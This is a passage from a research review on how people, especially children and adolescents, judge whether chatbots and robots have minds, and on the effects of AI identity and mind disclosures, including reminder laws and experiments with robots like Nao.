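- fluency
- unexpectedness

Self-reflection and emotionality were closely associated with perceived consciousness. Chatbots that seemed more knowledgeable seemed less conscious, and this association was strong. Comșa finds the result for knowledge surprising, because people usually treat competence as a humanlike quality, and suggests that the chatbots may have seemed too knowledgeable to resemble people.

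These are correlations from a small group of readers. They don't show that adding self-reflection to a reply would make the chatbot seem more conscious, since the samples probably differed in other ways. People who chat with a system may also notice different things from people who read a transcript.

If the link with self-reflection is causal, it creates a problem for mind disclosures, because a denial of consciousness is itself a reflection on the speaker's inner life. When Gemini 3 Flash denied being conscious, for example, it wrote "I don't have a 'self' behind the screen". A user might accept such a denial and still come away with a stronger impression that someone wrote it. Comșa notes the paradox of a system using "I" to deny that it has a self, and proposes an answer that avoids the first person.

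A direct test would have people use the same live chatbot, varying only its answer to one question. When a user asks about feelings, the chatbot could claim them, deny them in the first person, or deny them without using the word "I". In the control arm, it could reply that it will discuss only the task. The researchers would then ask participants to rate the chatbot on capacities that none of the answers mentioned. If self-reflection suggests a mind, the first-person denial should lower the ratings less than the impersonal one. Comparing the claim with the denials would also show whether claiming feelings changes beliefs more than denying them, or the reverse, as the video results hint. Afterwards, the researchers would need to tell participants who saw the chatbot claim feelings that the answer was chosen for the experiment and not based on evidence.

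### Whether to keep reminding people

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the idea that people are less likely to become dependent on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it is not human. This idea is policymakers' rationale for requiring companion chatbots to disclose repeatedly that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the researchers' argument, and Campos-Castillo explains it in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*.

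The researchers argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do nothing, because several studies found that people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew what they were talking to. They also think reminders could strengthen attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Finally, reminders could hurt some users, who take comfort from a companion but are sad that it is artificial. An isolated person may feel even more alone when the app brings this up, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

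The claim that reminders may do nothing has the best support, since it agrees with the British experiment and with Weizenbaum's account of his secretary and ELIZA. The claim about stronger attachment is less secure and partly conflicts with the first. If users confide in a chatbot because they already know it isn't human, a reminder could make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind more often. Also, in the small experiment with "Sam" and "Chatbot D12", people wrote more to the chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human.

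Reminders could cause distress without telling users anything new, because a reminder of a painful fact can hurt someone who has known it for years. But evidence that some users feel this sadness doesn't show that scheduled reminders make it worse. The fear about suicide is based on individual deaths, which can't show what effect reminders would have. The paper offers good reasons to test reminders, but it can't establish how often they cause harm.

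The case for reminders is stronger if they are meant to interrupt people rather than inform them. Someone who knows that a companion is a program can lose sight of it after two hours of affectionate conversation, and a reminder might bring it back to mind just before a decision, such as whether to follow the companion's advice or stay up another hour. California's notice for minors combines the identity reminder with a suggestion to take a break, which could work even if the reminder doesn't. Reminders may also help the few users who are mistaken about what they are talking to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts and may do less harm when the conversation is less emotional.

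Part of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of disclosure as one. Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's reminder must include the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That wording was in the Assembly's bill but not in the enacted law, which covers only identity. Attached users already know what they are talking to, which is a good reason to expect little from the enacted notice. That reason applies much less to a reminder that the companion has no feelings, because some of those users don't believe this. Such a reminder could change more minds than the enacted one, and might also cause more distress.

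Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. A company could test whether they do by randomly assigning adult users to a reminder every hour or every three hours. Both schedules would comply with New York law, which requires a reminder at least every three hours but allows more. The company could also vary the wording, showing some users only the identity statement and others the same statement with a suggestion to take a break.

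Either trial would have to recruit people who have long conversations, because someone who chats for 40 minutes never reaches a three-hour reminder. The people who do reach it are probably among the most attached. An average across all users could hide both the benefit and the harm, so the company should measure loneliness before the trial starts and report results for isolated users separately.

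The trial should measure distress as well as belief and attachment. To detect a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in a distress score with 80% power, it would need about 1,570 people in each arm. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If one user in 1,000 would have a mental health crisis during the trial anyway, and more frequent reminders doubled that to two in 1,000, the company would need about 23,500 people in each arm. A smaller trial that recorded no extra crises would be only weak evidence against that risk, so the company should set in advance the level of distress at which it would stop sending the reminders being tested.

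## Finding out what children think about the minds of machines

Under New York's new statute on minors, what a child is likely to conclude from talking to a chatbot can become a legal question. The questionnaires researchers use with adults are a poor way to answer it, because the interview often affects children's responses more than the machine does.

### Why adult methods fail

Young children tend to agree with adults who question them. If an interviewer asks "Does the chatbot have feelings?", a child may say yes because it seems the friendlier answer. A list of such questions can therefore produce a high score even if the child has no view. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) notes that studies of children and robots often produce ceiling effects, possibly because children give the answer they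 think is wanted. In the paper's own study, 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 spent about eight minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, then rated their trust in it at an average of 4.60 out of 5.

Rating scales cause other problems. A child who sees the robot as completely like a friend has no good answer to "The robot feels a bit like a friend", because even "applies completely" would mean it is only a bit like one. Negative statements are harder still, because a child who thinks a chatbot has feelings would have to say so by disagreeing with "The chatbot does not have feelings". Researchers therefore shouldn't copy the negative wording of a notice into a children's questionnaire.

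Children can also hold beliefs that an adult might think incompatible, such as that people built a robot and that it gets sad. A researcher who asks only whether people built the robot could therefore wrongly conclude from a "yes" that the child sees it as a mere machine. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* describes many studies in which children credited technology with some lifelike qualities and not others, so a child's answer about one quality doesn't show what the child believes about the rest.

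### Designing an interview for children

Researchers can begin with practice items that let children try out the answer scale on familiar subjects. Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues used "I like candy" and "I like Brussels sprouts". A plainly false item, such as "A fish can ride a bicycle", would also help, because a child who agrees with it needs more practice before the real questions.

Splitting each question in two makes it easier for children to answer. HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* (2025) describes the children's version of the IDAQ, the questionnaire about a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise. The interviewer asks, for example, "Does a computer think for itself?", and the child holds up a thumb-up or thumb-down card. A child who says yes is then asked how much, and chooses from bars of increasing height that stand for "a little bit", "a medium amount" and "a lot". Scores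 range from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot). Bars are better than a row of faces because a smiling face suggests that one answer is nicer than another.

The children's version has 12 items, four each on technology, nature and animals, and meets all 13 of the database's criteria, which the adult version does not. However, *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, which presents a rival questionnaire, argues that some of the questions are too complex for children. One item, "Does the ocean know what it is?", would puzzle many adults too. Like the adult total, the children's total is better as a background variable than as an outcome, but researchers can keep the cards and bars and ask about the product they are testing.

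An interviewer should read the questions aloud, since a written form partly tests reading ability. Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues used the same answer format throughout. They had children answer in a different room from the robot, with an adult who had not introduced it. Being away from both the robot and the person who introduced it probably makes it easier for children to say something unflattering about the robot.

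Asking children the same questions about a chatbot, a person, an animal and a toaster helps show how much of the chatbot's score comes from a tendency to say yes. Suppose 98% of children say a person can feel sad, 90% say a dog can, 50% say a chatbot can and 20% say a toaster can. Correcting for the toaster answers, in the same way as for false recall of a notice, gives an estimate that (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5%, believe a chatbot can feel sad. The question about the person identifies children who say no to everything. A dog has feelings but can't talk, so a child who says it can't feel sad may be treating speech as the sign of a mind.

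Sorting tasks avoid yes-or-no questions. A child puts pictures of a baby, a cat, a lamp and a chatbot into boxes marked "can feel", "can't feel" and "not sure", or places them along a line from computer to person. The options matter, because a child who thinks a chatbot is neither a computer nor a person has nowhere to put it on that line. Letting children make and name their own piles is slower but doesn't impose the researcher's categories.

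Finally, the interviewer should ask children to explain their answers. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked children whether it was okay to yell at a device. One 10-year-old said no because "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly". Another said no "because the robot will actually feel really sad". Both answers would get the same score, but only the second child's reason was about feelings.

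### The false-belief task

Psychologists have a well-tested way to study children's understanding of minds without asking about minds directly. In the classic version, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally returns, the researcher asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the ball was moved. A child who gives this answer understands that someone can act on a false belief.

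Children's answers change noticeably between the ages of three and five. According to *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025), children come to understand mental states gradually, starting with basic desires and later false beliefs.

Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, adapted the task to smart speakers. A person doesn't learn a fact that someone tells another person in a different room, but a smart speaker may immediately have information given to another speaker on the same account.

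Participants watched videos of a man called Scotty, who talks to two people or to two Google Home speakers. Both people, or both speakers, are called Paisia. They look different, though the speakers have the same voice. The story has three steps:

1. In the office, Scotty tells the first Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus" and asks for his favourite song. Paisia plays it.
2. In the dining room, he tells the second Paisia that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and this Paisia plays that.
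3. He returns to the office and asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The video stops, and the researcher asks which song Paisia will play.

If Paisia is a person, she should play "The Wheels on the Bus", because she hasn't heard about the change. If the speakers are connected, the first one should play "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". (The researchers varied which song came first.)

Dietz and colleagues randomly assigned 57 adults to watch either the people or the speakers. Adults who saw people mostly chose the first song (95% interval 64 to 100%), while those who saw speakers mostly chose the second (95% interval for choosing the first song, 0 to 35%). Owning several speakers made no clear difference, so adults must have learned elsewhere that devices share information.

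The researchers then showed the videos to 131 children aged 3 to 8 over video calls and also asked them three standard false-belief questions. The children's answers about the two people correlated at 0.66 with their scores on those questions, which is good evidence that the new task measures the same ability. Older children chose the first song more often, but they did so for the speakers as well as the people. By age five, children expected the two speakers to hold separate "beliefs".

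The comparison with people is needed to interpret this result. A three-year-old who can't yet follow a false belief tends to answer with the latest fact, "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Adults give the same answer for the speakers, but the child has reached it by mistake. A researcher who had shown children only the speakers might have concluded that they understand speakers less well as they grow up.

Asking "Is it alive?" would not have uncovered this misunderstanding, because a child can say correctly that a smart speaker isn't alive and still be wrong about what information it has. This matters because a child who tells a secret to the speaker in her bedroom may not expect the one in the kitchen to have it. The song question also has a correct answer, doesn't mention feelings, and gives the child no hint of which reply would please the researcher.

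Dietz and colleagues found no clear evidence that children treated people and speakers differently, but they didn't run an equivalence test. The study covered six ages and two versions of the video, so only about 11 children of each age saw each version. If 8 of 11 choose the first song, the 95% interval for the share choosing it runs from 43% to 90%. The oldest children's answers about the speakers seemed to begin to vary with their experience of such devices, so an adult-like understanding may have been starting to appear.

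Expecting separate memories doesn't prove that a child sees two minds either. If Scotty wrote one song in a red notebook and another in a blue one, any child who understood notebooks would expect to find the first song in the red one. Repeating the experiment with notebooks would help show whether children were treating the speakers as people or as ordinary objects that store things separately.

### Beliefs about familiar devices, from age 4 to 11

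Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 in the north-eastern United States about Amazon's Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum and Nao. The interviews moved online in April 2020, so the results predate ChatGPT by more than two years. Each child watched a short video of each device and answered two-part questions scored from 0 to 3.

| Average answer | Roomba | Alexa | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
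| Has mental abilities, such as thinking (0–3) | 0.66 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Wrong to hit it or yell at it (0–3) | 1.84 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Like a computer (0) or a person (5) | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

Alexa's and Roomba's scores for mental abilities aren't quite comparable, because the researchers grouped the questions separately for each device. Alexa's score included getting scared and getting upset, for example, while Roomba's didn't. Children's answers about Roomba's feelings grouped with their answers about physical experiences such as pain, while their answers about Alexa's feelings grouped with those about thinking. Children therefore seem to have pictured Alexa as something that could think and feel without having a body.

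Younger children attributed more mental abilities to all three devices, and the score fell by 0.16 points with each additional year of age. On a straight line through Alexa's average of 1.06 at age seven and a half, a four-year-old would give Alexa about 1.6 and an 11-year-old about 0.5. Scores for experiences such as hunger and pain also fell with age, most steeply for Nao.

Yet age made no clear difference to whether children said a device was more like a person or a computer. Even the youngest generally put Alexa near the computer end of the scale. A test with only this question would therefore have missed most of the change between ages 4 and 11.

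The children also heard about devices that hurt someone's toe or made someone cry. Few thought the device had done it on purpose, but between 74% and 84%, depending on the device and the harm, said it could have chosen not to. This belief weakened with age. Children aged 4 to 9 expressed it more often than chance would predict, but the 10- and 11-year-olds did not clearly do so. The interviewer explained what "programmed" means only to children who seemed confused or asked. Of these 16 children, 81% said the device could go against its programming, compared with 49% of the others. Because the two groups may have differed before the explanation, this is weak evidence about whether explanations work.

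Some words change meaning as children grow. When a device did something harmless that it was programmed to do, older children were more likely than younger ones to say it acted "on purpose". They probably meant "by design", not that the device had intentions. A researcher who took "on purpose" as a sign that a child thought the device had a mind would have wrongly concluded that this belief becomes more common with age.

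These comparisons are between different children, not the same children over time. An 11-year-old in 2020 was born before voice assistants were common, while a four-year-old may have heard one from birth. Part of the age difference could therefore be generational, and today's four-year-olds won't necessarily share those 11-year-olds' views at 11.

Research on robots fits the general pattern. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 415 children, comparing a human boy, a humanoid robot and other targets. Overall, the children thought robots had mental lives and deserved moral concern. Older children were more likely to deny that robots have experiences, and adults overwhelmingly denied it.

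### Smart speakers at home and whom children trust

Children can be sociable with a device without believing it has much of a mind. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2021 study of voice assistants by Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch, in which 46% of children aged 6 to 10 said an assistant can think. In the same study, 65% said it can be a friend, 48% said it would be good to spend time with when lonely, and 41% would trust it with a secret. At least 19% must therefore have said that an assistant can be a friend but not that it can think. They may have been using "friend" loosely, as a child might of a favourite toy, so the 65% is weak evidence that children thought the assistant had a mind.

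Selective-trust experiments test whether children track who gets things right. A child watches one speaker name familiar objects correctly while another calls a ball a shoe. The two speakers then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the researcher asks which name is right. Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman reported in 2020 that even three-year-olds preferred a robot that had been accurate over one that had not. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that preschoolers also use a computer's past accuracy to decide whether to trust it, but that in some experiments five- and six-year-olds preferred to ask a person rather than the internet.

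This method suits disclosures about an AI's limits better than disclosures about its mind, because a child can trust an accurate calculator without thinking it has a mind. It may also make children look better protected against wrong answers than they are. Children in these experiments could recognise the errors because they already knew what a ball was. A child who asks a chatbot about volcanoes usually can't tell when an answer is wrong, and so can't judge the chatbot by its past accuracy.

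### What has changed with language-model chatbots

Voice assistants like those in these studies mostly gave short, predictable replies. One six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa couldn't get upset because she had tried it and Alexa had replied, "I'm not sure about that". Current chatbots would usually give longer answers, so children today have fewer clumsy ones to learn from.

Langer and colleagues introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot", which wrote stories and made pictures in front of them, and to a human teacher, Ms. Shelby. The children then saw 128 texts and images and decided which of the two had made each one. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse, so children don't seem to learn the difference from familiarity alone. They could therefore learn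 something new from an identity label on AI-generated content, unlike the British adults, who already believed the information on their labels.

Of these children, 95% said the SmartBot was not alive, but they disagreed about its other qualities. The questions were imperfect. For example, "Does the agent always give you correct information?" counted towards the agency score, although a child could also answer yes about an encyclopedia.

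*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studied 23 children aged five and six, only two of whom had used an AI chatbot before. Each child told stories with a chatbot running on GPT-4, with a parent, and then with both together. The chatbot appeared on screen as Fluffo, an animated red panda. Afterwards, the children answered yes-or-no questions from the Attribution of Mental States scale, which *Shall I Trust You?* describes as 25 questions in five groups. Counting the yes answers gives each group a score from 0 to 5.

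| Kind of ability | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions, such as happiness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The researchers dropped the fifth group of questions, on desires and intentions, because 12 of the 23 children had missing answers. The chatbot's remaining scores were very high, but the study didn't include an object that plainly has no mind, such as a toaster, so we can't tell how many yes answers came from children who would have said yes to anything. The researchers had also introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who said that Fluffo could be happy may have meant the red panda in the story rather than the program that produced its words.

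During the storytelling, the children wore caps that shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood, which rises where the brain is more active. The researchers focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working out what others think. Among the 18 children with usable recordings, those who thought the chatbot could see and hear tended to have more activity on the right side of this area than the other children when alone with it (a correlation of 0.68), but less when a parent joined in (−0.66).

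Kim, Chin and colleagues suggest that children who see the chatbot as perceptive work harder to interpret it, and that a parent can do some of this work for them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The session with both partners always came last, when the chatbot was no longer new. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the average of all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it elsewhere, and the two correlations partly overlap as a result. Children with more activity when alone with the chatbot also tended to report feeling more scared at the end, but this finding was exploratory, and most children reported little fear.

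Measuring brain activity can't replace the interview, because it may show that a child is thinking hard about what Fluffo will do next, but not whether she believes Fluffo has a mind.

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies published from 2022 to August 2025, excluding those in which a script or a hidden person produced the replies. A recurring outcome was what they call "dual consciousness", when children hold two conflicting views of a chatbot at once. The evidence came largely from children's remarks, observations and parents' reports, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Jayathilake and Ma call for studies that follow children over time, which would also help to separate the effects of age from those of growing up with chatbots.

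### A new kind of thing, or a strange kind of person?

Researchers disagree about why children give these mixed answers. Severson and Carlson (2010) raised the possibility that lifelike robots form a new ontological category, a basic kind of thing like people, animals or tools. On this view, a child can say without confusion that Alexa thinks but isn't alive, because she has formed a concept that adults who grew up without such devices lack. Supporters can point out that children often place robots between humans and computers, and still do so after researchers tell them that a robot lacks human psychological capacities.

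Others think that children apply what they already know about people to machines. Dietz and colleagues interpret their results this way, at least for younger children. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* concludes from earlier research that young children are eager to think about a robot's mind as they would a human's. In an experiment reported in *Theory of Robot Mind* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019), most of the 20 typically developing children aged five to seven could work out what a robot with a false belief would do.

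Neither side's evidence is decisive. The average answer can fall between "computer" and "person" even if individual children don't see something in between. In the interviews by Flanagan and colleagues, ratings of Nao averaged 2.08, but their standard deviation was 1.72, about what it would be if children had used all six answers equally often. Many children must have placed Nao firmly at one end or the other.

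The false-belief results have a different weakness. Datteri (2025) discusses the suggestion that people can predict a robot's behaviour equally well whether or not they believe it has mental states. If so, a child might use the idea of a belief to predict what a robot will do without thinking it has one, much as an adult says that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. Severson and Carlson also ask whether children's ideas about robots are real beliefs or pretend ones.

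Children don't apply everything they know about people to robots. Manzi and colleagues (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, found that preschoolers inferred what a person liked from where the person looked, but didn't do the same for a robot. This is evidence against the idea that children see a robot as just another person, but it doesn't show that they put robots in a new category, since they may simply doubt that a robot's eyes can see.

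*Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a conceptual review, argues that researchers who say children attribute human qualities to a voice assistant are relying on their own idea of what is uniquely human. A child who has always heard machines talk may not think of conversation as a human quality. This is a good reason to be careful with questions about whether a device is "smart" or "friendly". It matters less for questions about whether a device feels pain or shares information with a neighbor's device, because a wrong answer to those is wrong however the child understands "human".

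The two accounts make different predictions about learning. People use categories to extend what they know, so a child who learns that one robin lays eggs will expect other birds to do so. Researchers could show children that two smart speakers share what they hear, and then ask about two robots, two tablets running a chatbot, two people and two notebooks. If children have a category for talking machines, they should expect the robots and tablets to share information too, but not the people or notebooks. If they think of each device as a kind of person, they should keep expecting each one to have its own memory until someone corrects them about that device.

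## What children and adolescents believed after a disclosure

Many children think a machine can have a mind, so telling them that a robot is a machine may not change their beliefs about its mind. A mind disclosure addresses those beliefs directly. The most thorough test of a mind disclosure with children is the 2020 experiment by van Straten and colleagues, which used the robot Nao.

### An adult explains what a robot lacks

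In six Dutch primary schools, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which asked for the child's name and favourite colour, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child. An adult interrupted each session 14 times, telling a randomly chosen half of the children about something robots lack and the other half unrelated facts, for example about fairy tales.

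The explanations covered intelligence, self-consciousness, emotion, having an identity, and understanding other people. When Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, the adult said that robots don't have favourite things. When Nao mentioned that people are happy when they win, she said that robots are made of plastic and wires and "can't be happy or sad". She also demonstrated some of these claims. She turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. When Nao asked the child to choose between two foods, she suggested that the child answer "pizza" instead, and Nao couldn't respond properly.

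A different adult then questioned the children in another room. Those who had heard the explanations remembered them well. On a five-point scale, they averaged 4.68 when asked whether the first adult had given such explanations, compared with 2.25 for the other children.

The last column of the table gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in children's scores their group accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

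| What children rated (1–5 unless stated) | Unrelated facts | Explanations | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike qualities, first scale (adapted from the children's IDAQ) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Humanlike qualities, second scale (adapted from Godspeed) | 3.53 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| Being alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| Similarity to the child | 2.74 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Human (1) or machine (9) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 0.08 |
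| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.08 |
| Feeling of being with a real person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.01 |

Every difference except the one for closeness is statistically significant. Shares of variance exaggerate the contrast between rows. A share of 0.69 corresponds to an effect size d of about 3.0, and a share of 0.08 to a d of nearly 0.6, which is still a fairly large effect.

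The researchers conclude that the explanations did not affect closeness, but they didn't run an equivalence test. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.10, so the explanations could have reduced closeness by as much as half a standard deviation.

Children who heard the explanations trusted Nao less, but their trust also varied more. Its standard deviation was 0.94, compared with 0.53 among the other children, so some probably lost a lot of trust while others lost little or none. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children may have come to doubt Nao's goodwill and honesty in general. Children may instead have felt that Nao had kept quiet about something the adult then revealed, in which case some of the lost trust would come from the adult exposing the robot rather than from what children now thought of its mind.

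### Belief or repetition

The largest effect is also the easiest to explain as children repeating what they were told. The first scale asked whether Nao chooses what it does, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The adult had told the children that Nao can't choose, can't be happy, can't think about itself and can't think for itself. A child could get a very low score just by remembering what she said.

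The researchers used the second scale to check for this, but it is only a partial check because some of its items overlap with what the adult had said. One item was "Nao is like a machine", and the adult had said outright that Nao is a machine. Another was that Nao remembers talking with the child, which conflicts with her statement that Nao "doesn't even know that we are here".

Ratings of whether Nao was alive are better evidence of a change in belief, because none of the 14 explanations mentioned life or death. These ratings fell by 1.16 points (d of about 1.35). The children had to draw that conclusion themselves, although "not alive" follows easily from "machine". As a control, the researchers also asked whether Nao was more like a human or an animal, which the explanations should not have affected. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that children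 weren't just moving every answer away from "human".

Children's overall judgement of whether Nao was more like a human or a machine changed much less. Those who heard the explanations averaged 6 on the nine-point scale, closer to the midpoint than to "machine". They may have learned facts about Nao without changing their general view of it. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children may not understand that a humanoid robot is more like a machine than a person, even after an adult repeatedly tells them so.

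But the pictures on the scale could explain this more simply. The scale used a man and a woman to represent "human" and a laptop to represent "machine". Nao has a head, arms and legs and had just danced, so a child who believed everything the adult said could still have thought the robot was only slightly more like a laptop than like a person.

The explanations probably changed what many children believed, but by less than the drop of almost two points on the first scale suggests. The study doesn't show how long the change lasted. The children answered right after meeting Nao, and the researchers later gave everyone the same information, which left no control group for a later test.

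### A robot that denies its own mind

An adult gave the explanations rather than the robot, partly because a robot that describes its own lack of self-awareness seems to be showing self-awareness. A child who heard Nao say "I don't know that I exist" could reasonably ask how it knew that.

A machine can deny being self-aware without contradicting itself. A talking lift could announce that it has no feelings without knowing anything, because an engineer recorded the words. But people usually take a sentence beginning with "I" as the speaker's report about itself, which seems to require self-knowledge. The difficulty is therefore greatest when a machine denies being self-aware, and smaller when it denies getting hungry, because a speaker doesn't need hunger to report that it has none.

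A first-person denial can also distort the measurement. A robot that says "I am a robot" gives children a good reason to agree that "Nao knows that Nao is a robot", but on the first scale, agreement with that item counts as seeing the robot as more humanlike. The disclosure could raise the score on that item while lowering it on the other three, so researchers who test a machine's statements about itself should report such items separately.

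Three members of the team later had a robot give the information itself. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 talked to a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the others did. The analysis linked both effects to how much the children anthropomorphised the robot, and the effect on closeness also to how similar to themselves they thought it was. So the robot's denial apparently did not, on average, convince children that it had a mind.

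That analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers could randomise which children heard the disclosure, but not how much each child anthropomorphised the robot. A child who found the robot's talk about its limits dull might have rated it as both less humanlike and less of a friend, without one judgement causing the other.

Closeness fell when the robot spoke but did not clearly fall when the adult did. Children may be hurt more when a new friend tells them it has no feelings than when someone else tells them. But the later experiment, in which the robot spoke, also had nearly twice as many children, so it was more likely to detect a small effect. If the explanations in the 2020 experiment lowered closeness by 0.14 points, as the averages suggest, an experiment that small would usually have missed the effect. The two results may therefore not conflict, and only an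 experiment that randomly varied the speaker could show whether the speaker matters.

The later result complicates a conclusion van Straten drew from her doctoral research. In an announcement by the University of Amsterdam, she said that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the robots' limitations. She inferred that children might benefit from such friendships without being deceived. That could still be true, since a child can feel close to a robot while believing that it feels nothing. The 2020 paper compares this to children's attachment to television characters, comfort objects and imaginary companions. But the 2023 experiment suggests that the disclosure can weaken the friendship.

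### Showing children who is in control

The adult in the 2020 experiment told children that the computer inside Nao determined what the robot did, but an assistant in the room was operating it, and most children didn't notice. The adult's disclosure was therefore partly misleading. Robot researchers often use this arrangement, called a Wizard of Oz set-up.

In *The wizard and I* (2022), the team tested what happens when children know about the operator. In an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, the researchers independently varied whether they were open about the remote control and whether Nao described itself.

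| What children rated | Openness about the operator | Nao describing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Fell | No effect reported |
| Anthropomorphism | Fell | No effect reported |
| Similarity to the child | No effect reported | Fell |
| Being alive, feeling of being with someone, closeness, trust | No effect | No effect |

Openness about the operator changed children's view of the robot's abilities, perhaps because it gave them evidence as well as a claim. The lack of other effects is less informative because each comparison was between two groups of roughly 84 children, which gives 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.43 or more.

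In *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022), the robot Nao talked to 293 children aged 7 to 10 in a science museum. It shared personal matters with some children and only facts about itself with others. Children who heard the personal version thought Nao was worse at understanding how children feel, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps personal disclosures from a robot seemed false to them.

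Nao's questions, which the researchers varied separately, made children trust it more and believe more strongly that it could understand their thoughts. So if a chatbot states that it understands nothing and then asks a child thoughtful questions for half an hour, the questions may undo some of the statement's effect.

### Why earlier experiments found no change

Earlier researchers had found that information about robots made little difference to children. Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, studied 22 children aged 3 to 7 who played a sorting game with Tega, a fluffy robot. An experimenter introduced Tega to some children as "your new friend" and to others as "the robot", using the pronoun "it". The two groups gave similar answers about Tega afterwards. Overall, 74% of the children said Tega could think, and every child said it could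 be happy.

The children's gaze did differ, but not consistently. Children who had heard the machine introduction looked at Tega more than the other children did while viewing pictures with it (46% of the time, against 34%), but less during its last full turn in the game (20% against 49%). Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that gaze may reflect views that children can't put into words. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the two differences point in opposite directions and the researchers compared many behaviours.

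Van Straten and colleagues describe two more null results. Turkle and colleagues explained to children how a robot worked and let them control it, but the children still felt it was a companion. In a study by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children credited a robot with feelings and free will even after watching someone program it.

Van Straten and colleagues think that these studies gave children the wrong information. The earlier researchers told children that robots are machines and explained how robots work, but didn't tell them that robots can't think or feel. A child who believes that machines can have minds has no reason to change her view of a robot when she learns that it is a machine.

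This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not isolated it, since their script mixed both kinds of information. The adult called Nao a machine, mentioned its plastic and wires, and denied that it had feelings. *The wizard and I* also counts against a strict version of it, because openness about how the robot worked lowered anthropomorphism without Nao denying that it had a mind.

The earlier methods may also have hidden real changes. Van Straten and colleagues note that Bumby and Dautenhahn questioned children in groups, and that Kory Westlund and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, which can't show whether a child has become less sure. Small samples may have hidden changes too, since an experiment with 11 children in each group has 80% power only for effects of about d = 1.2 or larger. The introduction of Tega was also only a few sentences long, while the Dutch experiment gave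 children 14 separate explanations.

A direct test would use one robot, one age group and one set of questions. One group of children would hear only that people built the robot and how it works, a second only that it can't think or feel, and a third only unrelated facts. If van Straten and colleagues are right, what the first group hears should have little effect on their beliefs about the robot's mind.

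### Adolescents and a chatbot that says it has no feelings

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied adolescents and chatbots rather than children and robots. They recruited 284 pairs, each made up of an American parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 15. Of the adolescents, 94% had used a general-purpose chatbot and 58% had used a companion app.

Every participant read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, a warm chatbot told the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, a chatbot that the researchers call transparent said that "AI doesn't experience feelings" and spoke about what many students feel. The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

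| Rating | Warm chatbot | Transparent chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

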